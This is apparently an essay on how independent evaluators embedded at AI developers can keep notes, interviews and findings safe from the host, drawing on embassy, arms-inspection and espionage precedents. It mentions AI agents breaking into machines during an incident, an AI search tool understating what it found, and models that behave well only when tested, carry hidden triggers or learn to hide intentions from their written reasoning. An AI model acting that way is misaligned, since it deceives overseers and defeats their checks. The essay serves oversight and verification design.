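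Escorts need to be used carefully because no law gives evaluators an outside authority to appeal to if an escort gets in the way. The most sensible arrangement is probably to let evaluators move freely around the offices after a security check and a few days of introduction, and to require escorts only where a single visit could do serious damage, such as in rooms where staff handle model weights. The escort should come from the security team, since an employee of the team under evaluation has a personal interest in the outcome. Evaluators should also be able to publish how often they were escorted and how long they waited for an escort.

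## Notes, messages and private interviews

An escort sees only what an evaluator does in his presence, but the company's computers can record her whole working day. Suppose she suspects that someone switched off a monitoring system in August to save money. The computers could record that she searched the company's documents for "monitoring" and "August" and opened three incident reports twice. They could also record that she messaged an engineer, booked a room with him for half an hour and then started a draft headed "Undisclosed outage".

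Anyone who can read an evaluator's notes, messages and interview records knows what she suspects, whom she has talked to and roughly what her report will say. She may have accused nobody, and her suspicion may be wrong. A manager could still prepare an explanation, or speak to the engineer involved, before she asks any official questions.

### What a host can see

A company laptop often backs up its files to the administrator automatically, without the user noticing. Many companies also install leak-detection software that records which files someone opens, prints or copies to a drive. Some of these products take screenshots.

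The company can also see which websites a laptop on its network connects to. Encryption normally hides what the user reads and writes there, but the company can decrypt the traffic if it installs its own security certificate on the laptops it issues. An encrypted messaging app protects messages in transit, but it doesn't help much if software on the laptop takes screenshots. The room calendar shows who met whom, and a video-call system may produce a transcript.

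AI tools also leave a record of evaluators' work. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack analysed OpenAI's transcripts with OpenAI's own model, so its questions passed through the systems of the company it was investigating. Those questions would reveal most of the team's theories. OpenAI probably could have read them, though there is no public sign that it did.

All of this is possible with ordinary office technology. Anthropic's and OpenAI's actual practices are unknown because the published terms don't cover them. Neither company appears to have disclosed whether it logs evaluators' searches, who may read their drafts and messages, or how long it keeps the records. Neither has publicly promised not to look at this material. It is also unclear whether METR's researchers at Anthropic may write their notes on their own computers.

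Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said that an OpenAI team had gone through all his communications, which led to an accusation of leaking. thezvi, who relays his account in *OpenAI #8*, had seen no denial. American employers may generally read what their staff write on company systems, and an evaluator using a company laptop probably has no stronger claim to privacy unless her contract gives her one.

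Developers have to keep some records. If a file turns up at a competitor, a log of who opened it may be the only way to find the thief. But a developer can keep such a log without reading anyone's drafts. It could allow two named security staff to open evaluators' records, for a stated reason, and tell the evaluators' organisation each time they did.

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and withholds information at the strictest level from most of its own staff (METR, 2026). But if a METR researcher types a note at that level on a developer's laptop, the developer's administrator may be able to read it.

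### Who can edit the report

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much control a developer could have over what evaluators published, even before they worked on its premises. METR did the work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would look only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

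METR was therefore relying on OpenAI's goodwill, which it disclosed in a footnote. Reports on other evaluations done under similar contracts may not include such a disclosure.

For the August report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the scope and terms of its work in a general way, and that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted it. Some of the redactions were tiny. For example, the word "big" replaces part of one AI agent's name because OpenAI considered that part intellectual property. Readers can see that something is missing, but they can't judge what secret the name could give away.

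In September both companies publicly promised evaluators more freedom than this. But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both were privately asking for strict editorial control because they feared the findings could reveal trade secrets. One person said Anthropic's position seemed to have softened by 8 October.

Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published, and it reserved the right to approve reports only when the evaluator was new to it. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

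Neither answer really contradicts the sources. Anthropic objected only to a description of "all" its discussions, and a company that doesn't approve the full text can still remove the passages that matter. Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but almost everything an embedded evaluator reads is confidential, so the clause could give the developer a veto over what she publishes.

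The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were much better. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications and can require it to redact only customer data, privileged information and model architecture, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic took out.

METR's right to comment publicly on what Anthropic withholds is most useful if METR has seen the missing text. In 2025 Anthropic gave it both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that Claude might sabotage the company's work, according to METR (2025). A reviewer who has read both drafts can tell the public whether the redactions hide anything important. If Anthropic withholds a document from METR, METR can only report that it didn't receive it.

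Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo will publish two reports, one on what training rewarded and one on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversion. According to the terms quoted by thezvi, OpenAI can ask Apollo to take out confidential material, even if a conclusion rests on it, but a result that merely looks bad for the company has to stay in. "Confidential" covers far more than Anthropic's three categories. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, but readers could still be told that a safeguard is weak without seeing any of the evidence.

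thezvi also reports that Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit, because such models are a large part of the reason for having evaluators inside the company.

A dash in the table means that the published terms don't cover the point.

| Work | Could the developer block publication? | What could it redact? | Could the evaluators disclose redactions? |
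|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Yes, for anything that depended on non-public information | Non-public information | – |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August | – | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring, October | The evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary | Sensitive information | Not independently |
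| METR at Anthropic | No | Customer data, privileged information, model architecture | Yes, and they can dispute them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | – | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | They can explain how redactions affect the conclusions |

### When an employee tells an evaluator something

A document may show that a team cancelled a safety test, and an engineer who was there can add that nobody expected the model to pass. Tom's Guide reported that METR's proposed method for investigating incidents includes interviews with employees, transcripts and a study of the training conditions. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale gave the reason in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program*: "They help you find your blind spots."

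METR wants such interviews to be private, but the published terms at OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of that. Assessors must involve OpenAI when an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches them, so that employee can't raise a concern quietly. Anthropic's staff can speak more freely to METR, except about the three categories that the company can redact, according to Infobae. But Anthropic doesn't appear to have promised to keep managers out of interviews, or to refrain from asking who said what.

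Apollo also needs OpenAI's help to publish what employees tell it. For example, an approved engineer might say that a monitoring system raised no alerts for nine days because someone had switched it off.

1. Apollo looks for records. If the logs show that the system was off, Apollo has established the finding independently and doesn't need the engineer's word.
2. If it finds no records, it asks OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the information.
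3. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo can publish the information, subject to the usual redactions.
4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

This rule is fair because the engineer may have misunderstood what happened, and a rumour in an evaluator's report looks like a finding. But to get an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it heard. If only four people knew that the system was off, OpenAI can easily guess who talked. Apollo could make guessing harder by sending ten questions at once, nine of them based on documents. It could also ask OpenAI to have someone outside the monitoring team handle the request, so that the engineer's manager doesn't see it.

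### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI employees have a recent reason to be careful, because the company dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the week of 28 September, while it was still negotiating with outside assessors.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings about the loss of ways to monitor what AI agents think.

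KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives the other two accounts. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

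OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in their dealings with an outside evaluation group. It claims that its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" that their public letter left out. It denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. The Associated Press noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company was no more specific than that. METR declined to comment.

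Outsiders can't tell who is right. Companies often keep the details of a dismissal private, sometimes for the employee's sake, and Wang's account leaves open whether she read anything in the inbox after she stopped needing it. But OpenAI has asked the public to believe there was a serious breach without describing it, and two of the three say the company objected to their contact with outsiders.

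The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on the answer. OpenAI had chosen Korbak to talk to METR, and by his account it fired him over how he did it. His former colleagues don't know what he said or wrote that was wrong, so they can't tell which conversations are safe. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes the three asking OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The November list of approved staff meets this request in part, because employees on it know that they may talk to the assessors, but it doesn't cover what they may say.

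OpenAI has not disclosed what evidence it used in the case, but if its investigators read Korbak's messages to METR, they probably read METR's replies too. A host can learn what evaluators are asking by searching its own employees' accounts, even if the evaluators write on their own computers.

### Whistleblower law and safe harbours

The law gives little protection to evaluators or the people who talk to them. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, protects only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Leading AI developers may not punish these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company who have authority over them or can investigate.

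The act does not protect an employee who confides in METR over lunch, because METR is not on its list of recipients. Much of what evaluators want to hear also falls below the act's threshold for a catastrophic risk, which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A badly designed safety test may fall far short of that. The act also does not protect METR's researchers from losing their access, because they are not the developer's employees.

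The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows any individual, including an evaluator, to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not let anyone publish the secret. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would cover contractors as well as employees, but an evaluator whom the developer doesn't pay might not count as a contractor.

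Some researchers have proposed safe harbours, in which a company promises people who test its models in good faith that it won't sue them or close their accounts. The US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, noted that court rulings had not fully dispelled independent researchers' fears. But the safe-harbour proposals are mainly for people who test public products from outside. They would not help an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement, and they don't cover employees. The AI Evaluator Forum's call for protection from retaliation has no legal force.

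Nuclear plants have much stronger rules. Workers may speak privately with inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about radiation safety. Federal law forbids employers to punish anyone for reporting a safety problem to the commission, and employment agreements may not prohibit such reports. A worker fired for reporting a problem has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate the worker with back pay.

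A similar procedure would have suited the dispute at OpenAI. An official could have examined the messages and decided whether the three researchers had leaked secrets. If they had, OpenAI could have proved it without publishing anything confidential.

### Diplomatic bags and chemical samples

Embassies have almost complete privacy from their hosts. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations grants them inviolability, which legally bars the host from entering, searching, seizing or detaining. Under Article 24, an embassy's archives and documents are inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", so a file that a diplomat leaves on a train is still protected.

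Article 27 requires the host to let an embassy communicate freely with its government, including in code, although the embassy needs the host's consent to install a radio transmitter. The host may not open or hold a diplomatic bag, or arrest the courier who carries it. Any package can be a diplomatic bag if it carries the right markings and contains only official articles.

Governments have abused the rule that diplomatic bags may not be opened. In July 1984 kidnappers drugged Umaru Dikko, a former Nigerian minister living in London, and put him in a crate bound for Lagos as diplomatic baggage. British customs officers at Stansted airport could open the crate because it lacked the proper markings. An AI developer could not reasonably let evaluators carry out a bag that it may never open, since a small drive could hold its training code and perhaps a model's weights.

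The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent. It makes inspectors' papers and correspondence as inviolable as a diplomat's, and lets inspectors use codes to communicate with headquarters. Their samples and approved equipment have similar protection. But within 24 hours of finishing an inspection, the team must give the host its preliminary findings in writing, with a list of the samples and copies of the data it is taking away. The host may also keep part of every sample. The host's written comments go into an annex to the final report, so it can dispute a finding without changing it.

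An AI developer could copy this fairly easily. For example, a METR researcher leaving for the day might declare twelve log excerpts and two charts, and the company could check those for secrets without reading her notes.

The convention is less helpful on interviews, because inspectors may question a plant's staff only with representatives of the host present. The UN Security Council went further in November 2002, when Resolution 1441 required Iraq to let weapons inspectors interview anyone in private, inside or outside the country. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported in March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and that only 10 had accepted on its terms. Employees of an AI company risk their jobs rather than their lives, but they may also worry about who saw them enter the room. Evaluators could reduce this worry by interviewing everyone on a team for half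 an hour each, so that nobody stands out.

### Four days in a Baghdad car park

After the Gulf War, Iraq promised inspectors wide rights over documents, including the right to examine and copy any relevant record. On 23 September 1991, a team led by David Kay of the International Atomic Energy Agency found papers on Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in a Baghdad building. Iraqi officials took the papers from the inspectors and returned them hours later, with some missing.

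The next day the team found more documents in a second building, and this time it refused to give them up. The Iraqis would not let the inspectors leave with the papers, so 44 people spent four days in the car park, sleeping in and around their vehicles. Kay used their satellite telephone to give interviews to news organisations abroad. After the Security Council threatened Iraq, the inspectors and the Iraqis made an inventory of the documents, and the inspectors drove away with them.

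Iraq's promise did not protect the papers on the first day. On the second day, the inspectors could physically hold on to them and tell the world what was happening, and governments with armies were ready to act. An evaluator whose notes exist only on a company laptop can't protect them this way, because the company can disable her account remotely. A non-disclosure agreement may also stop her from telling a reporter what was in her notes. She could still describe the dispute if her contract let her publish the fact that she had lost access.

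The team also held the originals, so Iraq could no longer alter them. An evaluator could get part of that protection by recording a digital fingerprint of each important file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. She could send the codes to her organisation every evening, and they would later show whether a file had changed. The developer would have little reason to object, because the codes reveal nothing about the files' contents.

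### What a contract can copy, and what needs law

A contract can give evaluators most of the formal protections that diplomats and chemical weapons inspectors have. The developer can promise not to open evaluators' notes, to let them keep those notes on their own devices, and to check only the material they declare. It can agree to redact only within narrow categories, to give a written reason for each redaction, and to finish within a fixed period, such as ten days, after which the evaluators may publish. It can also promise not to try to identify any employee who speaks to them.

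Such promises are hard to enforce. An evaluator may never find out that someone read her drafts, and if she does, the harm is hard to put a price on. The contract could set a fixed payment for each breach and let an outside auditor inspect records of who opened her files. It should also give employees the right to enforce the promise not to retaliate, because otherwise only the evaluators' organisation could sue over it, and METR might not want to sue a company it needs access to.

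A contract also can't bind people who haven't signed it. California is suing OpenAI over the summer's incidents, and a court in such a case could order an evaluation group to hand over its notes, including the names of employees who spoke in confidence. California law gives journalists some protection against such orders, but it is doubtful whether evaluators qualify. Evaluators can reduce the risk of exposing employees by keeping names out of their notes. A statute would be needed to protect the notes from court orders altogether, as an embassy's archives are protected.

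Legislators could also make it an offence to search an evaluator's papers or punish a source, and could give a regulator the power to demand the logs. An employee could then rely on these protections even if the developer ended its agreement with the evaluators or had never signed one.

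## Testing rooms, computers and records that the host supplies

Authentication of equipment is an examiner's check that a device the host supplies or holds works as claimed and that nobody has altered it. Without this check, an altered laptop could expose an evaluator's notes despite the host's promise not to read them. Her findings may also be wrong, even if her work stays private, if the host gives her the wrong model to test or a log with missing pages.

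The United States learned how hard this is at its Moscow embassy, where Soviet intelligence bugged a new office building and the typewriters in the old one.

### A building made in Soviet factories

Under a 1972 agreement, the Soviet side supplied the materials for the foundations and structure of the new U.S. embassy building in Moscow and did the work, according to the embassy's *About the Embassy*. The Americans reserved only the interior of the top four floors for their own builders. Soviet factories cast the concrete columns and beams off site, where no American was watching.

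American officials expected bugs in the embassy being built in Moscow, but their intelligence agencies were confident of finding and disabling them, according to Hyde (1990). Hyde was the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, and his *Introduction to 'Embassy Moscow'* is a harsh account. The contract allowed nine American supervisors on the site, and at times only five were there. In 1980, six months after work on the foundations began, the KGB defector Victor Sheymov warned that the KGB would hide devices in the concrete and steel beams. Hyde says independent confirmation came in 1982, but construction continued for another three years.

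In August 1985 the United States locked Soviet workers out of its new Moscow embassy. Inspectors then found the building "permeated with Soviet eavesdropping devices", according to *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990), a fact sheet by GAO, Congress's audit office. Ordinary X-rays had missed the devices, and the Americans found them only with a new type of detector, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy*. Experts thought they would need two to five years to learn whether the devices could be neutralised. Senator William Cohen preferred a new building to waiting "to find out it is just one giant antenna", The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel* reported.

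The bugged office block accounted for $23 million of the $190 million complex, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Urges Demolition of U.S. Chancery*. By 1990 the State Department wanted $270 million to demolish and rebuild it, and GAO thought that might be too low. Congress eventually provided $240 million. American builders with security clearances took the block down to the sixth floor, then used American materials to add four floors and a penthouse. The embassy could move in on 5 May 2000, more than twenty years after laying the cornerstone.

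The Soviet Union was more careful with its buildings in the United States. The architect John Carl Warnecke recalled in the Los Angeles Times (1987) that it refused precast concrete and that its staff X-rayed each piece of steel the night before it went up. The Soviets had already found bugs in the walls of their residences in Washington, so the Americans were evidently planting them too.

As the Soviet Union was collapsing in 1991, the head of the KGB, Vadim Bakatin, gave the American ambassador plans of the embassy bugging and some of the devices (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*). The KGB said the plans were complete, but Arthur Hartman, who had been ambassador until 1987, said in an interview excerpted by Calvin Heit that he did not know whether it had revealed everything. The Americans could not have told from the plans alone whether any devices had been left out.

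### Sixteen typewriters

In 1983 French intelligence told the Americans that it had found a Soviet bug in one of its own coding machines, according to *Accelerating Transformation*, a chapter of the State Department's history of its security service. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications, decided to replace almost all the plug-in equipment in the Moscow embassy and search the old equipment in the United States, a project it called GUNMAN.

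*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the NSA's official history of the project, describes the search. The agency shipped ten tons of new equipment to Moscow in May 1984 and brought the old machines back to Maryland, where about 25 people took them apart and X-rayed them. The head of communications security offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug. On the evening of 23 July, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter, so he X-rayed the whole machine. The next morning, his colleagues argued about whether he had found a bug, because some models had memory circuits that might have explained what he saw. The location of the circuits, inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine, persuaded them that he had.

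A Selectric prints with a ball, which small metal arms turn and tilt into a different position for each character. The Soviet technicians had fitted arms with magnets in their tips. Sensors in the bar detected which arms moved, and a transmitter sent the result to a listening post in short radio bursts, in the same frequency band as Soviet television. The operators could switch the bug off by remote control when American inspectors came. The NSA engineers who took the devices apart found that they did not use sound, although *Accelerating Transformation* says they recorded the sound of the keys.

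Technicians eventually found 16 altered typewriters, 13 in Moscow and 3 at the consulate in Leningrad. The oldest had reached Moscow in 1976. In 1978, when the bugs ran on batteries, an American technician examined the embassy's typewriters and found nothing. He had assumed that a bug would draw power from the machine, so he X-rayed only the parts around the motor and switch.

Soviet intelligence probably installed the bugs while the typewriters were passing through customs. The State Department had shipped the machines without an escort, against its own rules, and left one in customs overnight. NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour per machine.

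Maneki gives no total cost for the project, though Congress provided $35 million in 1986 to improve embassy security. Nobody could establish which secrets had leaked through the bugs. The FBI tried to find out who had used the sixteen machines and where each had been located, but the embassy and consulate destroyed their records every two years.

Unlike the KGB, an AI developer doesn't need to hide a transmitter in an evaluator's laptop, because it already administers the laptop. There is no public sign that Anthropic or OpenAI has bugged an evaluator's room or equipment, and California makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without everyone's consent. Evaluators can learn more from the failed inspection of 1978, when the technician had the right machines but examined the wrong parts. An evaluator who searches her laptop for spyware could just as easily miss a filter on the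 server that sends it documents.

### A detector that neither side trusts

Arms inspectors have a harder version of the problem, because the host distrusts the equipment as much as they do. Suppose a state says a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead that it is about to dismantle. A radiation detector could confirm that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but its full readings would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. The host therefore has to be sure the detector doesn't store or transmit those readings, while the inspector has to be sure it doesn't report a warhead when the container is full of scrap.

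The usual answer is an information barrier, a closed unit that takes the full measurement, compares it with limits both sides have agreed, and displays only whether it passes. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002. A green light would mean, for example, that the container held more than an agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium. No arms treaty appears to have relied on an information barrier to confirm a warhead yet.

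Inspectors can test the barrier on objects whose contents they already know. It should show green for a plutonium sample and red for a block of lead. But a host could build in a hidden switch that turns the light green only during the real inspection, so the inspectors also need to look inside. They can't do that afterwards, because the host will not let them take away a device that has just measured a secret warhead. The procedure therefore runs in this order:

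1. Both sides agree on a design, and the host builds several identical copies.
2. The inspectors choose one copy at random for the measurement and others to take home and dismantle.
3. Both sides seal the chosen copy until they use it.
4. After the measurement, the host keeps that copy.

The host doesn't know in advance which copy the inspectors will dismantle, so it risks being caught if it alters any of them. Simple electronics are much easier to inspect. Researchers at Princeton built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s, partly because people can still check such a chip under a microscope, which nobody can do with the chips in a modern laptop.

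A short program could settle a dispute over a model's architecture if the evaluator only needs to know whether the design changed between two saved copies. The program would compare the copies and print "yes" or "no", and both sides could read through its code. The evaluator would first run it on two copies she knows are identical and two she knows differ.

Seals show whether someone has opened a device since the last check, though they don't stop anyone from opening it. The IAEA has long used metal seals with unique scratches on the inside, which it photographs before use and checks against the photograph when the seal comes back. For GUNMAN, the NSA packed the new equipment in plastic bags that the Soviet Union could not copy, put microscopic marks on the staples, and fitted the trailers with light sensors that recorded when anyone opened the door. An evaluation group could do something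 similar cheaply with glitter nail polish. Some security specialists paint it over the screws of their laptops and photograph the pattern, which nobody can reproduce.

Seals work only if people use them properly. In 1984 an NSA chemist visited a US Navy ship to see how it stored its secret code material, which came in a tamper-proof canister inside a plastic bag. The man in charge said the bags were good for keeping fish bait, and he had taken all of the material out of the canister.

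The IAEA shares some cameras and detectors with plant operators or with Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, which saves money and space. The agency can rely on a shared device only if the device digitally signs each reading as it takes it, so that inspectors can detect any later change. An AI developer's monitoring system could likewise sign each alert and send it to the evaluators and the company's own staff at the same time.

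### Opening five laptops out of twenty

How likely evaluators are to catch an alteration by random choice depends on three numbers. If there are N machines, k of them altered, and the evaluators dismantle n at random, the chance of finding at least one altered machine is

1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Take 20 laptops, of which 4 are altered, and suppose the evaluators open 5. There are 15,504 ways to pick 5 laptops from 20, and 4,368 of these include only unaltered ones. The evaluators therefore miss the alteration 28 percent of the time and find it 72 percent of the time. If only one laptop is altered, the chance falls to 25 percent. These are the same odds as for chemical inspectors choosing 5 buildings out of 20.

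For example, the first shipment of GUNMAN typewriters back to Maryland contained 44 machines, 6 of which had bugs. Opening 5 at random would have given a 54 percent chance of finding at least one bugged machine, and opening 10 would have raised this to 81 percent. But the formula holds only if whoever opens an altered machine recognises the alteration. If evaluators notice it only half the time, their 72 percent drops to about 43 percent. The 1978 inspection method could not have found a battery-powered bug, however many typewriters the technician examined.

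A 25 percent chance of catching a single altered laptop sounds poor, but the host doesn't know which laptops the evaluators will use either. Suppose a team of six draws 6 laptops for work and 5 to dismantle, and leaves 9 in the cupboard:

| Laptops altered, out of 20 | Chance that evaluators find at least one | Chance that they work on an altered laptop and find none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 30% |
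| 2 | 45% | 36% |
| 4 | 72% | 26% |
| 8 | 95% | 5% |

The host has the best chance of succeeding if it alters two laptops, but even then it is more likely to be caught than to succeed. That risk is probably enough to deter a company whose reputation depends on the evaluators' report. Evaluators could also choose rooms at random, by rolling dice an hour before a confidential interview. This would cost nothing, and the company would have to bug most of the building to be confident of hearing the interview.

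But sampling laptops won't detect an alteration in a server they all share. The twenty laptops would get their documents, search results and access to the model from the same few servers. If one of those servers leaves out certain records, dismantling all twenty laptops would not reveal it. The evaluators can't choose among servers at random when there is only one, and the company won't let them take it apart while its staff are using it. A software update from the server could also alter a laptop that passed inspection the day before.

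Data from the server may also be misleading without the company's knowledge. For example, OpenAI's copy of its agents' message board came from machines that the agents had broken into. Inspecting hardware doesn't help much with this, but evaluators can check the data they receive if they have answers to three questions.

### Is the model under test the model in use?

A company could give evaluators a more cautious version of its model than the one its staff use. It could also do this by accident, since developers keep many versions and change them often. Even the same weights can behave differently if the instructions or safety filters change.

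To check whether she is testing the same model that employees use, an evaluator can compare answers from the two. She sends both the same few hundred questions, many times each, and uses a statistical test to see whether the answers differ by more than chance. In 2024, researchers at Stanford did this with 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that did not match those of the weights Meta had released.

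The comparison works only if the company can't tell which questions come from the evaluator. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers in West Virginia uncovered the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for an embedded evaluator would be to sit beside an employee who is using the model for ordinary work and type the questions into that employee's session.

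This would still miss a model with a hidden trigger, such as a certain phrase that makes it stop behaving well. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) suggests looking for such triggers in the model's gradients, which measure how strongly its answers respond to small changes in the input or the weights. That requires much deeper access than asking the model questions.

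Zero-knowledge proofs would be a stronger form of proof, but their use here is still mostly a proposal. The company's computer would prove mathematically that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. The evaluator would hold a digital fingerprint of the weights and could check that the proof matched it. In one demonstration from 2024, a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes. Leading models are much larger, and evaluators ask thousands of questions. Secure enclaves might give a similar assurance faster, but they require trust in whoever runs them.

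### Are the logs complete?

Evaluators usually learn that a record is missing only when something else refers to it. Even an honest company may not know that a record is missing. For example, Anthropic searched for break-ins and missed the one in January.

Engineers already know how to build a log from which nobody can quietly delete an entry. Each new entry includes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone removes entry 612 from a log of 1,000, entry 613 no longer matches the one before it, and the person would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the gap. That changes the last entry's fingerprint, so an evaluator who wrote it down the evening before would notice. Web browsers rely on public logs of this kind to catch false certificates, which could let an impostor pose as a bank's website.

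A chained log can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If someone switches off a monitoring system for nine days, the chain continues unbroken on the tenth. Evaluators can look for such gaps by comparing the log with a record that the company keeps for another reason. If the monitoring log lists 9,000 agent runs in a week but the accounts show computing time for 9,400, the company has 400 runs to explain.

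Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed in 2023 that the chips should keep the second record by occasionally saving a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would have to account for each fingerprint with a description of the training run, and inspectors could repeat short pieces of the run to check the description. Shavit designed this for governments that want to verify each other's promises about AI. It would also suit evaluators well, because deleting a line in a log would not remove the fingerprint from the chip. But it needs chips with suitable software and someone who knows where they all are, and no developer appears to have adopted it.

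Routine deletion can also destroy records that an evaluator needs. The FBI's inquiry into the typewriters failed because records had been routinely destroyed. A developer that deletes its agents' transcripts after 30 days can truthfully tell an evaluator in December that it has none from September. She should ask for the deletion schedule on her first day and have the developer stop deleting relevant records while she works.

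### Does the search tool find everything?

Most company search tools show people only the documents their accounts may open, and don't indicate that others exist. Even if nobody has tampered with anything, an evaluator who searches for "monitoring outage" and gets four results can't tell whether there are more. At Anthropic, a METR researcher could ask someone on a risk assessment team to run the same search and compare the two lists. The company could also have the tool show how many results it is hiding.

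American lawyers have a more systematic check, called an elusion test. When one side in a lawsuit uses software to pick out relevant documents, it may have people read a random sample of the documents the software rejected. If an evaluator reads a random sample of 300 rejected records and finds none that matter, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 of the rejected records do. That is good evidence against a widespread pattern but not against a single damning email. If the search rejected 200,000 records, almost 2,000 relevant ones could still be among them.

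The check is especially useful when the search tool is an AI model, which may understate what it finds, as one did in the Hugging Face investigation. Reading a random sample of the originals gives an estimate of how often this happens.

However, the evaluator has to draw her sample from a full list of records, and the host supplies that list. Cryptographers have designed searchable indexes that could help. With each set of results, the server returns a proof that it left out no matching document, and the evaluator checks the proof against a fingerprint of the whole index that she recorded before her first search. No AI developer appears to offer this. The proof would also cover only documents in the index, so it would not reveal whether a document had been kept out of the index altogether.

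### Checking the developer's own answers

Evaluators have little choice but to ask the host for some facts. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, describes how METR tested what Anthropic told it. METR gave the company a list of assumptions to confirm, including that METR's access showed the model's raw reasoning rather than a summary, and that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. It also asked Anthropic to let employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

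METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had managed to interview one person, whose account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's.

METR's written follow-up questions achieved more. Anthropic first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave its bad intentions out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This looks like an honest mistake, and inspecting a laptop would not have revealed it. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

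One interview is a very small sample. Suppose 30 employees work on a model and 3 of them know that one of the company's answers is wrong. An evaluator who interviews one employee at random has a 10 percent chance of reaching someone who knows. If she chooses ten at random herself, the chance rises to 72 percent, but anyone who knows must also feel safe enough to tell her.

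## The duty to protect examiners from violence and threats

Even an evaluator who trusts her laptop and keeps her notes private depends on the developer's guards if someone attacks the building. The developer has no obvious reason to guard her badly, since the same guards protect its own staff. But because it is responsible for her safety, the developer can also keep her out of an area by calling it dangerous, and she may have no way to check whether it is.

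Diplomats have the strongest legal right to protection. Arms inspectors have similar legal rights but have still been shot at. Embedded evaluators in California have roughly the same rights as any other office visitor.

### What a host owes a diplomat

Article 22 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) bars the host state from entering an embassy and gives it a "special duty" to take all appropriate steps to protect the embassy from intrusion and damage. Article 29 requires the host state to take all appropriate steps to prevent attacks on a diplomat's "person, freedom or dignity".

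The word "appropriate" limits the duty. A state doesn't break the convention every time someone throws a brick at an embassy, but it has to respond to dangers it knows about. Two policemen at the gate may be enough on a quiet day but far too few when a crowd is marching towards the embassy.

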